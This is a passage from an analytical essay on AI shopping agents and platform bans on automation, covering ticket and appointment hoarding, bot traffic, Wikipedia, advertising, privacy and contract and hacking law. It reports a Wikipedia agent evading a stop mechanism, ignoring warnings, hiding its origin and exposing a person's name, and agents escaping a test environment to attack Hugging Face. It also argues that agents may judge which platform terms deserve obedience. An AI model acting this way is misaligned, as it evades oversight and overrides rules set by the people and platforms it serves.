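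The National Audit Office distinguishes resellers from cancellation checkers, which are much more like the woman's agent. A checker looks for appointments that have come free and alerts the learner, or tries to book one for her. It takes one appointment for one person who intends to use it. Another learner may miss out on that appointment, but the checker may also fill a late cancellation that would otherwise go unused.

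Hoarding is also the problem in restaurants. Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* reports on bookings made through its platform between April and October 2024. Bots and brokers failed to show up four times as often as Resy's users in general, and cancelled within a day of the meal twice as often. Resy gives only these ratios, so the number of empty tables is unclear. It also decided for itself which accounts to count as bots and brokers. But its explanation makes sense, because brokers have no reason to use reservations they can't sell.

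Econlib, an economics website, defends people who trade reservations because they help tables go to the diners who value them most. That defence is reasonable when somebody buys the reservation, although the highest bidder may just be the richest. It doesn't justify an unsold reservation that leaves a table empty while the restaurant turns people away. Honest diners can also pay for the defences against bots. Double Chicken Please, one of the New York venues in Resy's article, added a booking fee of $2.50 per person to make sure real people were booking.

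German consulates in the Middle East had a similar problem with free visa appointments, which scalpers sold to asylum seekers for up to $500. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) explains that the scalpers took all the slots, then cancelled each one and instantly rebooked it in a client's name. Rustamdjan Hakimov and colleagues designed a system that collects requests over a period such as a day and draws lots if requests outnumber slots. A cancelled slot goes into the next draw, so a scalper can't pass it to a client. In laboratory experiments, scalpers lost money under this system.

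None of these figures covers AI agents that buy for their own users. An agent that jumps ahead to get its user one concert seat takes that seat from another fan, but the five brokers in the FTC's complaint each held an average of 19 seats per event.

### Server load

Driving-test bots also made the booking website unreliable for learners who booked by hand, who faced a shortage of appointments as well. Requests rose from around 10 million a day in September 2024 to around 50 million a day a year later, with more than 94 million on the busiest day. The system, which is almost 18 years old, became unstable at peak times. When the agency introduced an important defence, bot developers got round it within a day.

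Across the web, software that collects training data for AI models makes far more requests than software acting for a particular person. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that 52 percent of crawler requests were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22 percent in spring 2025. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses a Cloudflare measure that covers only verified AI crawlers. Training made up 47 percent of their requests from July to September. Search and "user action", in which the software fetches a page because a person asked for something, together made up about 12 percent, up from 3 percent a year earlier.

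Pattison and colleagues cite an estimate that, at the 2025 peak, training scrapers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users. Such comparisons probably miss some agents that work inside a user's own browser. Even so, a website owner who complains about AI traffic is mostly complaining about scrapers.

Agent traffic is growing quickly. User-action crawling increased more than fifteenfold in 2025, according to Search Engine Land. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a 41.5 percent rise in agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026, based on data from the security company DataDome. In October 2026, the security company HUMAN counted requests from agents separately from those from scrapers. Meta's Muse made 59 percent of the agent requests and Perplexity's Comet made 3.6 percent, according to *AI agent traffic is now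 a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026).

These companies sell protection against bots, so they benefit when customers worry about the growth. A large percentage increase can also start from a very small number. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports that figure for September 2026 and counts all AI bots, including scrapers.

One agent can still send a website far more requests than one person does. Pattison and colleagues say that platforms have told them an agent answering a single question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human visitor. Suppose a website has 100,000 visitors a day who each make ten requests, or one million requests a day. If a tenth of those visitors send agents that make 200 requests each instead, the total nearly triples to 2.9 million. The site would have to pay for more servers or let its pages slow down for everyone.

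The woman's agent needn't add to this problem, because it can open the listing and pay for the lamp in about as many requests as she would make herself. An agent that has to find the best of 300 lamps may make many more requests. HUMAN found that 85 percent of agent requests went to product and search pages, which suggests that agents currently browse much more than they buy.

### Wikipedia's volunteers

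A company can buy more servers, but Wikipedia depends on unpaid people to check its articles. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers noticed the writing looked AI-generated, and that the account replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. An editor blocked it because Wikipedia already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch.

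When an editor later asked what the agent had been for, it answered at length and then posted a complaint about another editor's conduct. That editor searched the operator's public code to find out why a text string that had stopped the agent the first time no longer worked. Administrators then blocked the agent from editing even its own discussion page. On 19 March, volunteers reported a second suspected agent, which was ignoring warnings and hiding where it connected from.

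404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent defended its work, saying that its edits "cited verifiable sources". Even if they did, someone had to check the sources. According to The Wikipedian, the agent caused far more drama than damage, and one of its articles was a competent summary. The agent mainly took up volunteers' time. Editors also wrote more than 140 comments in a discussion about AI agents, but that discussion had begun in February, before the agent appeared, so the agent is responsible for only some of that effort.

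Wikipedia soon adopted stricter rules on AI writing. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed them, told Reporters' Lab (2026) that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Suppose an agent writes an article every 20 minutes and a volunteer needs half an hour to check each one. In a day, the agent produces 72 articles, which take 36 hours to check, more than four volunteers could do in eight-hour shifts. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is real because volunteers get tired of checking articles that an agent can keep writing without rest.

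This is the clearest case in which an agent acting for one person made work for people who weren't running a business. The editors who have to do the checking also helped write the rule, so the rule is much harder to dismiss as a way of protecting income.

### Who pays when an agent skips the advertisements

Suppose a marketplace handles one million orders a year and earns $5 from advertising on each. If agents place 20 percent of the orders and see no ads, the marketplace loses $5 in advertising revenue on each of 200,000 orders, or $1 million a year.

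Most advertising on a marketplace is for its own sellers' products, so the missing million used to come from them. They could spend less on advertising or spend the money on it elsewhere. The marketplace could accept the loss or recover it by adding a dollar to the sellers' fee on every order. The table shows how much each side gains or loses if the number of orders stays the same.

| What sellers do | What the marketplace does | Marketplace's owners | Sellers as a group |
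|---|---|---|---|
| Spend less on advertising | Accepts the loss | –$1 million | +$1 million |
| Spend less on advertising | Adds $1 to every fee | No change | No change |
| Advertise elsewhere | Accepts the loss | –$1 million | No change |
| Advertise elsewhere | Adds $1 to every fee | No change | –$1 million |

In the first row, the agents move money from the marketplace to its sellers, who might pass some of it on to shoppers through lower prices. Sellers as a group lose only in the last row, where they would probably try to raise their prices. Shoppers who have never used an agent place 800,000 of the million orders, so they would then help pay for the advertisements that other people's agents had skipped.

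The second row also doesn't show that some sellers lose money. A seller who used to advertise heavily saves more than the new fee costs, while one who never advertised pays an extra dollar per order and saves nothing. The marketplace could avoid this by charging five dollars on orders placed by agents and leaving the other fees alone, so that the people who wanted the convenience would pay for it.

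No public evidence shows which row best describes Amazon or eBay. EMARKETER says that few consumers use agents to shop so far, so the two companies may not have had to choose yet. It also warns that agents could set off "a race to the bottom on price", which would hurt sellers but benefit shoppers.

Advertising is more plainly a shared subsidy when it pays for free articles. A recipe website that loses this income may publish less or close. *Will Ad Blocking Break the Internet?* (Benjamin Shiller, Joel Waldfogel and Johnny Ryan, 2017) tested for this effect with data from a few thousand websites. A site lost about 0.67 percent of its traffic over 35 months for each additional percentage point of its visitors who blocked ads. The likely explanation is that sites with less money got worse and lost visitors, including some who had never blocked an ad. Sites that attract ad blockers may also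 have declined for other reasons, but this is still much better evidence than a publisher's prediction.

AI companies also take pages from publishers without sending many readers back. According to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, Anthropic's crawlers fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor they sent to a website in July 2025, and Perplexity's fetched 194. Such ratios don't show how many readers a publisher lost, because most of those pages might have had no human visitors that day. A Pew Research Center report that Pattison and colleagues cite is more relevant because it found that Google users are less likely to click on a link when the results include an AI summary. An agent that reads an article for its user could have the same effect.

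These findings don't apply directly to eBay, which still earns its commission when an agent buys a lamp. Perhaps advertising income lets a shop charge sellers less or deliver more cheaply. If so, other customers benefit from the advertisements, but the shop would need to show that it spends the money that way rather than keeping it as profit.

### Other people's information

The woman's eBay account may contain her sister's address, because she once sent a birthday present there. If she lets an agent into the account, that address may end up on the servers of a company her sister has never heard of and never agreed to share it with. An email or messaging account would expose far more of other people's information.

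Traffic figures show that agents reach places where this could happen, but not that it has happened. Pogorelec reports that Muse reached sensitive online forms. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports an eightfold rise in AI requests to login pages over six months. A count of requests doesn't distinguish a customer's agent, which has to open a login page to do its job, from a thief's program trying stolen passwords.

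When an editor asked about its purpose, TomWikiAssist published the full name of a person it identified as its operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing who its users are. Nobody could tell whether the name was correct, and a wrong name might have been worse, because a stranger would have taken the blame. In Britain, driving-test resellers kept using licence numbers that learners had given them for one booking, sometimes without the learners' knowledge, and some learners had more than 100 swaps made in their names. A loyal agent wouldn't misuse people's details in this way.

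Privacy also gets harder to protect as more people use agents. A man might refuse to let any AI company read his messages, but if ten of his friends connect agents to their accounts, his conversations with them may still pass through AI companies' servers. If all ten use the same agent, one company could learn a great deal about him, even if each friend shared only a few messages and none meant to tell a company about his life.

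### One order and a million orders

Other harms grow differently with the number of agents. An agent that buys the last ticket to a concert leaves one fan without a seat, even if no other agent buys one. A website that can handle 1,000 requests a second and gets 900 won't slow down because of one more agent, but it probably will if hundreds arrive together. A platform loses advertising income starting with the first order an agent places, but this affects other customers only if the platform raises its fees or cuts something they use.

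The developer of a widely used agent has to consider the combined effect of many purchases, because the agent will probably treat a million similar requests the same way. If a million people send agents to buy lamps that are in plentiful supply, nobody has to go without one. The servers needn't be overloaded either, if each agent makes about as many requests as a person would. A rule that an agent may keep only what it needs for the order would limit the risk to people like the sister. The remaining loss would be eBay's advertising income.

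There is strong evidence that other people are harmed when resellers hoard tickets and appointments, and when bots overload a booking system. There is also fairly good evidence of harm to volunteers, who lose time, and to websites that depend on advertising. Ordinary users' agents pose a credible risk of overloading sites or leaking other people's information, but so far the concern is based more on what could happen than on measured harm. The claim that other shoppers suffer when an agent skips a shop's advertisements is still only an assertion. eBay could support it by showing that it had raised fees or cut a service because agents were placing more of the orders.

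## How law treats one-sided terms

eBay could answer all of this in one sentence: the woman accepted a contract, and courts enforce contracts. A clause with the law behind it looks like more than a company's wish. But judges and legislators don't treat every clause alike. On 14 December 2016 President Obama signed two statutes about the rules that businesses set for their customers. One made it illegal to forbid honest reviews, and the other made it illegal to get round a ticket seller's purchase limits. Businesses had written both kinds of rule partly for their own benefit, and Congress struck down the first kind and put federal penalties behind the second.

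### Clauses that courts won't enforce

American courts can refuse to enforce a contract, or part of one, that is unconscionable. The leading case, *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), concerned a woman who bought household goods on instalments. The contract spread each payment over everything she had bought from the shop, so she owned none of it outright until she had paid for all of it. When she missed payments on a stereo, the shop tried to take back goods she had bought over about five years. The appeals court described unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice for one side, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other, and sent the case back for the trial court to apply that test.

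Before refusing to enforce a term, courts usually want some unfairness both in how the contract was made and in what it says. In 2007 a federal judge found both in a case about Second Life, an online virtual world whose operator had confiscated a user's virtual land. Under the terms, the operator could freeze an account on its own suspicion of fraud, while the user had to take any complaint to expensive private arbitration. The judge refused to enforce the arbitration clause.

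eBay's ban would probably survive this test. The woman had no chance to bargain over it, but it costs her a few minutes at a checkout, which is a long way from losing her furniture.

European consumers have an easier test to meet. Under a 1993 EU directive, a term that the parties didn't negotiate individually doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Britain has nearly the same rule in its Consumer Rights Act 2015. Courts generally can't use either law to review the price or the main bargain if the contract states them clearly. The directive also lists terms that may be unfair, such as one that lets a firm change the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. Amazon reserves a similar right in its American conditions.

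In 2013 the EU's highest court said that, to judge good faith, a national court should ask whether a firm that dealt fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume she would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. eBay could fairly assume that most buyers would accept a ban on bots that win auctions with last-second bids. It would have more trouble explaining to a buyer why she needs permission to use software to buy a lamp when forty are in stock.

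A British case shows that a term can pass this test even when a firm profits from people breaking it. Barry Beavis overstayed the two-hour limit in a free car park by 56 minutes, and the operator, ParkingEye, charged him £85. Such charges were ParkingEye's main income from the car park. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld the charge, largely because the time limit freed spaces for other shoppers and a reasonable motorist would have agreed to it. ParkingEye had also put up large signs, so Beavis could not easily argue that the rule was hidden in fine print.

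### Bans on honest reviews

In 2012 the online shop KlearGear demanded $3,500 from an American couple because the wife had criticized it on a review site. The shop cited a clause in its terms of sale that forbade customers to damage its reputation. When the couple didn't pay, KlearGear reported the sum to credit agencies as a debt. A court later awarded the couple more than $300,000.

Under the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a clause in a form contract is void from the start if it forbids a customer's review, charges a penalty for it or takes over the copyright in it. Offering a contract with such a clause is illegal even if the business never enforces it. The Act does not change defamation law, and a website may still remove reviews that are clearly false or misleading.

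Congress objected partly to one-sided drafting, since the Act doesn't affect a silence clause that both parties negotiated. But it voided silence clauses rather than form contracts in general, and these clauses keep useful information from the shop's future customers, who never signed the contract. A ban on comparing prices also keeps useful information from shoppers, but the Act probably wouldn't protect an agent that collects prices, because it covers only reviews and similar assessments by individual customers.

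### Breaking the terms without committing a crime

Most clauses are neither void nor backed by a special statute, so courts enforce them as ordinary contracts. But courts have become reluctant to treat a breach as a crime. The main American decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to search a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000 from a man who was working with the FBI. Van Buren had a valid login, but department policy forbade personal use. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, the hacking law that Amazon first used against Perplexity, and he received an 18-month sentence.

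The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The law punishes people who exceed their "authorized access", and the justices read this as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that someone either can or cannot enter a given part of a computer. An employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X breaks the law by getting into Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y for a forbidden purpose, such as writing a résumé to send to a competitor.

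The Court also considered how the government's reading would affect other people. If breaking a computer-use policy were a crime, checking sports scores at work or using a pseudonym on Facebook would be one too. Liability could also depend on whether an employer's lawyers had phrased a rule as a limit on access or on use, and the justices doubted that Congress had meant to make crimes depend on "the drafting practices of private parties".

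In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can put a gate down or only technology, such as a password, can. EFF argues that the rest of the opinion makes it hard to create a crime through clever wording in terms of service.

A lower court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, had faced that issue more directly a year earlier in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether hiring websites rank job seekers differently by race or gender. They planned to create fake job postings and applicant profiles and compare how the sites ranked the applicants. The sites' terms prohibited false information. Wilson and Mislove would label each posting and profile as fake so that nobody wasted time applying.

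Judge John Bates rejected the government's argument that a home page notice requiring visitors to accept even a single term could be enough to make a breach criminal. He reasoned that terms of service are long, changeable and easy to miss, so they don't give people fair warning of what could send them to prison. He also worried that letting site owners decide what counts as a crime "risks turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction".

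This is close to the critics' complaint that deference lets platforms decide an agent's ethics. But Bates was worried about prosecution, whereas if an agent refuses by mistake, the woman only has to buy the lamp herself. The ruling also left open whether the researchers could face a civil lawsuit. Still, their plan shows why a breach may be worth committing. Job seekers can't see how a site ranks them, and a company whose site discriminates has a strong incentive to forbid the test that would reveal it.

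### LinkedIn and hiQ

The dispute between hiQ Labs and LinkedIn produced opposite answers under hacking law and contract law. hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their own staff. LinkedIn ordered it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that later ruled on Perplexity's agent, sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage. Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* (2022) explains that the court found "serious questions" about whether hacking law covers public pages at all, even after LinkedIn had told hiQ to stay away.

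The judges also looked at LinkedIn's motives. *Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes their warning that if LinkedIn could ban only potential competitors from public data, this might "be considered unfair competition". LinkedIn was restricting access to profiles that belonged to the users who wrote them.

That November, a district judge held that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited scraping and fake accounts, and that hiQ had breached it. According to Proskauer's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (2022), hiQ had hired people to log in to LinkedIn and check employees' identities, and these workers set up false accounts after LinkedIn detected them. The judge left open some of hiQ's defences, including its argument that LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years and tolerated it.

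The companies settled in December. National Law Review's *LinkedIn's Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment* reports that hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment, which covered breach of contract and a CFAA violation based partly on using fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) points out that these conclusions don't bind later courts because the two sides agreed to them.

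So hiQ probably committed no crime by copying a public page, but it broke a contract by doing so. The contract ruling depended on what the agreement prohibited and whether hiQ had done it. LinkedIn didn't have to show that the copying had hurt any of its members. Similarly, eBay could call the purchase by the woman's agent a breach without naming anyone it harmed. Her position is otherwise much better than hiQ's, because her account is real and she isn't building a business on eBay's pages.

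### Ticket limits become law

Before 2016, a broker who got past a ticket seller's purchase limit had mainly broken that seller's terms, although some states had laws of their own. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, made it a federal matter. A person breaks it by getting round a security measure or other technical control on a ticket website, if the seller uses that control for one of two purposes:

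1. To enforce a posted limit on how many tickets a person may buy.
2. To protect posted rules about the order in which people buy.

Selling the tickets is also illegal if the seller took part in the evasion, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It exempts people who test a site's defences for research. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce it through civil penalties. The Commission brought its first cases in 2021, against three New York brokers.

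The BOTS Act's prohibition doesn't mention bots, despite the law's name. Under the Federal Trade Commission's reading in its case against Elite Events, a broker who evades ticket limits with hired people and false accounts can break it too. Software that buys two tickets under a two-ticket limit, without bypassing any controls, doesn't break it, so the prohibition fits the harm better than Ticketmaster's clause, which forbids all automated buying. But a fan's agent might still break the law by solving a CAPTCHA that protects the queue.

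Congress let ticket sellers set their own purchase limits, so a theatre that posts a limit of four tickets gets federal protection for that limit. But a ticket seller can't get the same protection for a ban on price comparison just by posting one.

British and EU rules on ticket bots are aimed at resellers, whereas the American Act also applies to a fan who cheats to get a seat for herself. Since 2018 it has been a crime in Britain to use software to buy more tickets than the limit allows, but only if somebody means to profit. In 2019 the EU banned traders from reselling tickets they obtained by using automated means to evade purchase limits. The Stopping Grinch Bots Act, proposed in Congress in 2021, would have extended similar protection to goods in online shops, but it failed without a vote in either chamber. It was also aimed at people who evade purchase limits or other controls on stock,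 which the woman's agent doesn't need to do to buy one lamp.

### A bill to override automation bans

The most developed American proposal for shopping agents would override platforms' terms. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in June and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

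Warner's June draft applies to consumer services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. It excludes the potter with her own website and the small recipe site, for which proportional restriction seemed too demanding. Amazon would almost certainly be covered. eBay is less certain, because the draft doesn't define who counts as a customer in a given month.

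Users of a covered platform could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post and change settings for them "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents, and the agents' makers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. The platform could still restrict the agents in some ways, as the table shows.

| What the platform wants to do | Under the June draft |
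|---|---|
| Turn away every outside agent | Forbidden |
| Refuse an agent whose maker hasn't registered | Allowed |
| Limit or charge for heavy traffic | Allowed, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of giving access |
| Block an agent that fails a security standard | Allowed, but the platform must publish the standard, report its reasons and give the maker time to fix the fault |
| Give its own agent a better interface than rivals get | Forbidden |
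| Rewrite its terms to keep agents out | Forbidden if this unreasonably denies access |

*AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour as an example of traffic a platform may limit. Under the fee rule, a platform might have trouble recovering lost advertising revenue through a charge on agents' orders, because that loss isn't obviously a cost of giving an agent access.

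Agents would also have duties to protect the user's data, follow her instructions, keep records of what they did and avoid profiting at her expense. They couldn't use her data for advertising. Nobody could waive these duties, even with the user's consent, and a term of service that conflicted with them wouldn't count in deciding what she could reasonably expect. The rules would therefore limit both a platform's power to exclude agents and an agent maker's power to contract out of its own obligations.

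These duties all protect the user, and none requires the agent to wait its turn or consider the combined effect of small losses to other customers. The draft does give an agent no greater access than its user has, so a limit of two tickets per person would bind both. But a fleet of fast agents could still take most of the seats, two at a time, so other customers would still depend on the platform to set a sensible limit on speed.

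### Objections to the bill

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill sends agents through a separate "door" and doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser. Comet works that way, and the woman's agent would probably buy the lamp that way too. The bill might therefore give her a right to use some other agent without clarifying the legal position of her current one.

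The bill also leaves open who pays for mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than she expected. The bill doesn't divide such losses among the customer, the hotel, the platform and the agent's maker. It also doesn't settle who pays for a purchase caused by prompt injection. A platform could reasonably object to having to admit agents without knowing who would cover these losses.

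Security became a more pressing worry the day Warner introduced the bill, when OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An investigation found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. Those agents weren't working for customers, so the incident is weak evidence of how a shopping assistant behaves. But Davis Wright Tremaine is right that a platform must also defend every interface it is required to open.

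In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman welcomes the aim of stopping "double agents", assistants that secretly work for the platform, but doubts that anyone can yet check for them. An agent's account of its own reasoning isn't reliable enough to serve as an audit record. Loyalty is also hard to define when a user shopping for a lamp hasn't said whether she cares more about price, quality or how it was made. If the agent picks a lamp from a company that pays the agent's developer, it might have cheated her or just misjudged her taste.

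Goodman is also concerned about the regulator. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission would decide which agents could register, and in 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. Taking the choice of agents away from Amazon is less attractive if a president could then pressure the commission over which ones to allow.

### Europe's nearest equivalents

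Neither the EU nor Britain appears to give people a general right to send an agent into an online shop. Goodman compares Warner's bill to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to cooperate with rival services in certain ways, and notes that the rules have been hard to enforce against Meta and Apple. The Act's main threshold, 45 million monthly users in the EU, is close to the bill's. But the Act's strongest duties to connect with rivals cover operating systems and messaging services. On marketplaces such as Amazon's, users can have their own data sent to a company they choose, which isn't the same as having an agent place an order.

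Bank customers have had something closer to Warner's proposal since 2018. Under EU payment rules, which Britain also adopted, a customer can authorize an outside company to read her account or start a payment from it. The company must first register with a regulator or get a licence. The bank may refuse access only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" connected with fraud or unauthorized use. Pattison and colleagues propose nearly the same test for agents. Because banks must meet this test even though a mistake can cost far more than the price of a lamp, a shop's permanent ban on agents looks harder to justify. The rules also support checking agents before giving them access. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up similar schemes in other industries.

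Competition law offers another way to challenge terms that exclude AI services. In late 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp to exclude general-purpose AI chatbots, while keeping its own assistant there. The European Commission opened an investigation that December, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order access restored while the investigation continued. The excluded chatbots were rival services that people messaged on WhatsApp, not agents working inside a customer's account. Still, the Commission was examining whom the new terms would shut out, and Meta could not defend them merely by pointing to the contract.

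### Legal force and ethical weight

When a court enforces a clause, it decides that the company has a claim, not necessarily that the customer did anything wrong. Damages for breach of contract normally cover the loss the breach caused. If eBay sued over the lamp, it might prove a few cents of lost advertising, and the judge might award a token dollar. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that a legal duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you will pay damages if you break it. That is too cynical as an account of promises, but it fairly describes what the woman's agent learns from the clause being enforceable, which is what might happen to her account and her money.

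An act can also be unfair when no statute forbids it. The BOTS Act doesn't apply to a folk club with 150 seats, but an agent that evades the club's two-ticket limit and buys twenty tickets wrongs the other fans in the same way as it would at a stadium. It would also have wronged them in 2015, before the Act was passed.

The two 2016 statutes still give an agent useful evidence, because Congress sorted the rules largely by their effect on other people. It outlawed evading ticket limits, which hurts other fans, and voided bans on reviews, which hurt other shoppers when customers obey them. Legislators don't always sort rules this well, since companies lobby them. Ticketmaster itself supported the BOTS Act. A law that a platform asked for deserves some of the same suspicion as a clause it wrote, although opponents at least get a chance to argue against a bill.

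If a customer had posted an honest warning about a shop in 2015, she might have breached a clause that Congress made void the following year. Few people would say that she ought to have kept quiet and let other customers lose their money until the law changed. The same objection applies to the view that an agent should obey eBay's clause until Congress overrides it, although leaving legislators to judge such terms would at least keep the decision out of the hands of a machine.

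## How to tell clauses that protect other people from clauses that protect platform income

Congress has legislated on ticket limits and bans on reviews, but no statute covers most of the clauses an agent encounters. A fairness-protecting clause mainly stops some users from gaining at others' expense, while a rent-protecting clause mainly preserves what the platform earns by controlling access. An agent has good reason to follow the first kind even if nobody would notice a breach, and much less reason to follow the second. Platforms don't label their clauses this way, and eBay's ban on buying agents does some of both.

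### Terms that a sale needs

In *The Shape of Consumer Contracts*, the contract scholar Andrea Boyack distinguishes constructive from destructive standard terms. Constructive terms set up the exchange, for instance by stating what the company is selling and for how much. Destructive terms exist only to reduce the legal rights the customer would have if the contract did not address them. In Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Contracts Must Be Based on Real Agreement Not Clicks*, Boyack's examples of destructive terms are a waiver of the right to sue and a $1 cap on damages.

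Under Boyack's proposal, a customer accepts the constructive terms by buying the product. The destructive terms bind her only if the company proves she knowingly and voluntarily gave up a right. At present, the customer usually has to show why a term shouldn't bind her. In 2017, for instance, customers escaped an arbitration clause because Samsung had put it on page 97 of a health, safety and warranty guide. Boyack thinks judges are wrong to look only at whether a clause was visible, because moving it to page one wouldn't have given customers any more choice.

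American commercial law already does something similar for businesses. When a buyer and a seller send each other conflicting forms but go ahead with the deal, their contract can consist of the terms that both forms share, and the law fills the gaps. Consumers have no form of their own, so Boyack wants the law to fill the gaps for them too.

The distinction works well for a $1 cap on damages but badly for rules about how people use a service. A theatre can sell a seat without having a two-seat limit, so the limit isn't obviously constructive. It doesn't take away a legal right either, because nobody has a right to buy six seats. Boyack could reply that the limit describes the theatre's offer of at most two seats. But then eBay could say that it offers lamps only to people who order by hand, and any restriction would become part of the offer.

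Boyack's distinction concerns what the company and its customer owe each other. A ticket limit mainly benefits other fans, who aren't party to that sale. Sorting automation bans therefore also requires asking about people outside the deal.

### Eight questions

1. Who is worse off if one person breaks the clause, and who is worse off if everyone does?
2. Does the clause concern a rival good, such as a concert seat?
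3. Would the platform let a person do the same thing at the same speed and volume?
4. Does the platform exempt its own agent or its paying partners?
5. Would a narrower rule do the job?
6. Does the platform enforce the clause when enforcement costs it money?
7. Would other users want the clause if they understood it?
8. Has a legislature adopted or voided similar rules?

The questions about human users, exemptions and narrower rules come from the principles that Pattison and colleagues published, and U.S. Senator Warner's draft bill has versions of all three. The question about what other users would want adapts a rule of American contract law. The questions about losses, rival goods, enforcement and legislation combine the arguments about fair play with the evidence about bots in a new way, so they have had less scrutiny.

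### Who loses, and how many breaches it takes

If only the platform would lose when people break a clause, the clause can't be protecting anyone else. One breach may do no visible harm, though, so the agent also has to consider the effect of many breaches.

To answer this properly, an agent would need to know how many items are in stock, how many people want them and how close the servers are to their limit. It can often see the stock but not the server load, although slowing responses from the site are a clue.

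Not every loss counts as harm. A seller who charges ten dollars more than his rivals is worse off when shoppers compare prices, but he has no right to expect that they won't. Imagining that everyone does the same thing can also make harmless acts look bad. If every eBay customer bought the same lamp at noon, the stock would run out and the site might crash, but that is no reason for one customer not to buy it. The agent should instead consider how many people might realistically send agents on the same errand.

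It is quicker to check whether the good is rival, since an agent can often see scarcity from a stock count or a queue. The answer may change from day to day, as a restaurant table that is scarce on Friday evening may be empty on Tuesday. A shop with a full warehouse may also write "only two left" to hurry its customers, so an agent should check whether other shops have plenty. Some harms, such as a leak of the sister's address, have nothing to do with scarcity.

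### The same act by a person

If eBay would let the woman place an order by hand, a ban on her agent placing the same order restricts the use of software rather than the order itself. The ban might still be sensible, but eBay has to explain what difference the software makes.

An agent can find much of the evidence for whether a clause protects other people in the platform's rules for human customers. Ticketmaster limits how often anyone may reload a page, so an agent that reloads constantly breaks a rule that also applies to humans. Zhang and Xu similarly exclude software that defeats CAPTCHAs, evades payment security or ignores rate limits from the delegation right they propose.

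Comparing an agent with a person can mislead when software encourages more people to act. Suppose 100 people check a restaurant's website each morning for a cancelled table, and another 4,900 then send agents to check once each morning. Each agent does only what a person could do, but if one table comes free, each of the original 100 people now has a one in 5,000 chance of getting it, down from one in 100. This needn't be unfair, because the newcomers want a table too, but it gives the restaurant a reason to start a waiting list.

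The comparison can also be too strict. An agent might open 300 lamp pages in five minutes, which no person would do, without noticeably slowing the website.

### Exemptions

If an act harms other people, it does so no matter who made the software, so a platform that exempts its partners' agents from a ban has to explain why they are treated differently. To judge whether the ban protects people or income, an agent would need to know what those partners did to qualify for the exemption, which platforms rarely publish.

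In a related test that Pattison and colleagues describe, competition lawyers consider whether a company's conduct would make economic sense if it didn't exclude rivals. In a 1998 case, the medical company C.R. Bard lost because the redesign of its biopsy gun did nothing except shut out other firms' needles. Keurig faces similar accusations over coffee machines that reject other firms' pods.

eBay would probably still want its ban if it had no partner and no agent of its own, because it would still want people to look at its advertisements. So the ban could pass the competition lawyers' test and still mostly protect eBay's income. A platform that turns away everyone's agents may be protecting its income too. An unexplained exemption is therefore a reason to doubt a ban, but the lack of exemptions is only a weak reason to trust one.

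### Narrower rules

A platform that bans much more than it needs to may have another aim. A ban on all buying agents might relieve crowded servers and deter hoarding, but it also stops an agent from buying the lamp, even though that purchase needn't cause either problem.

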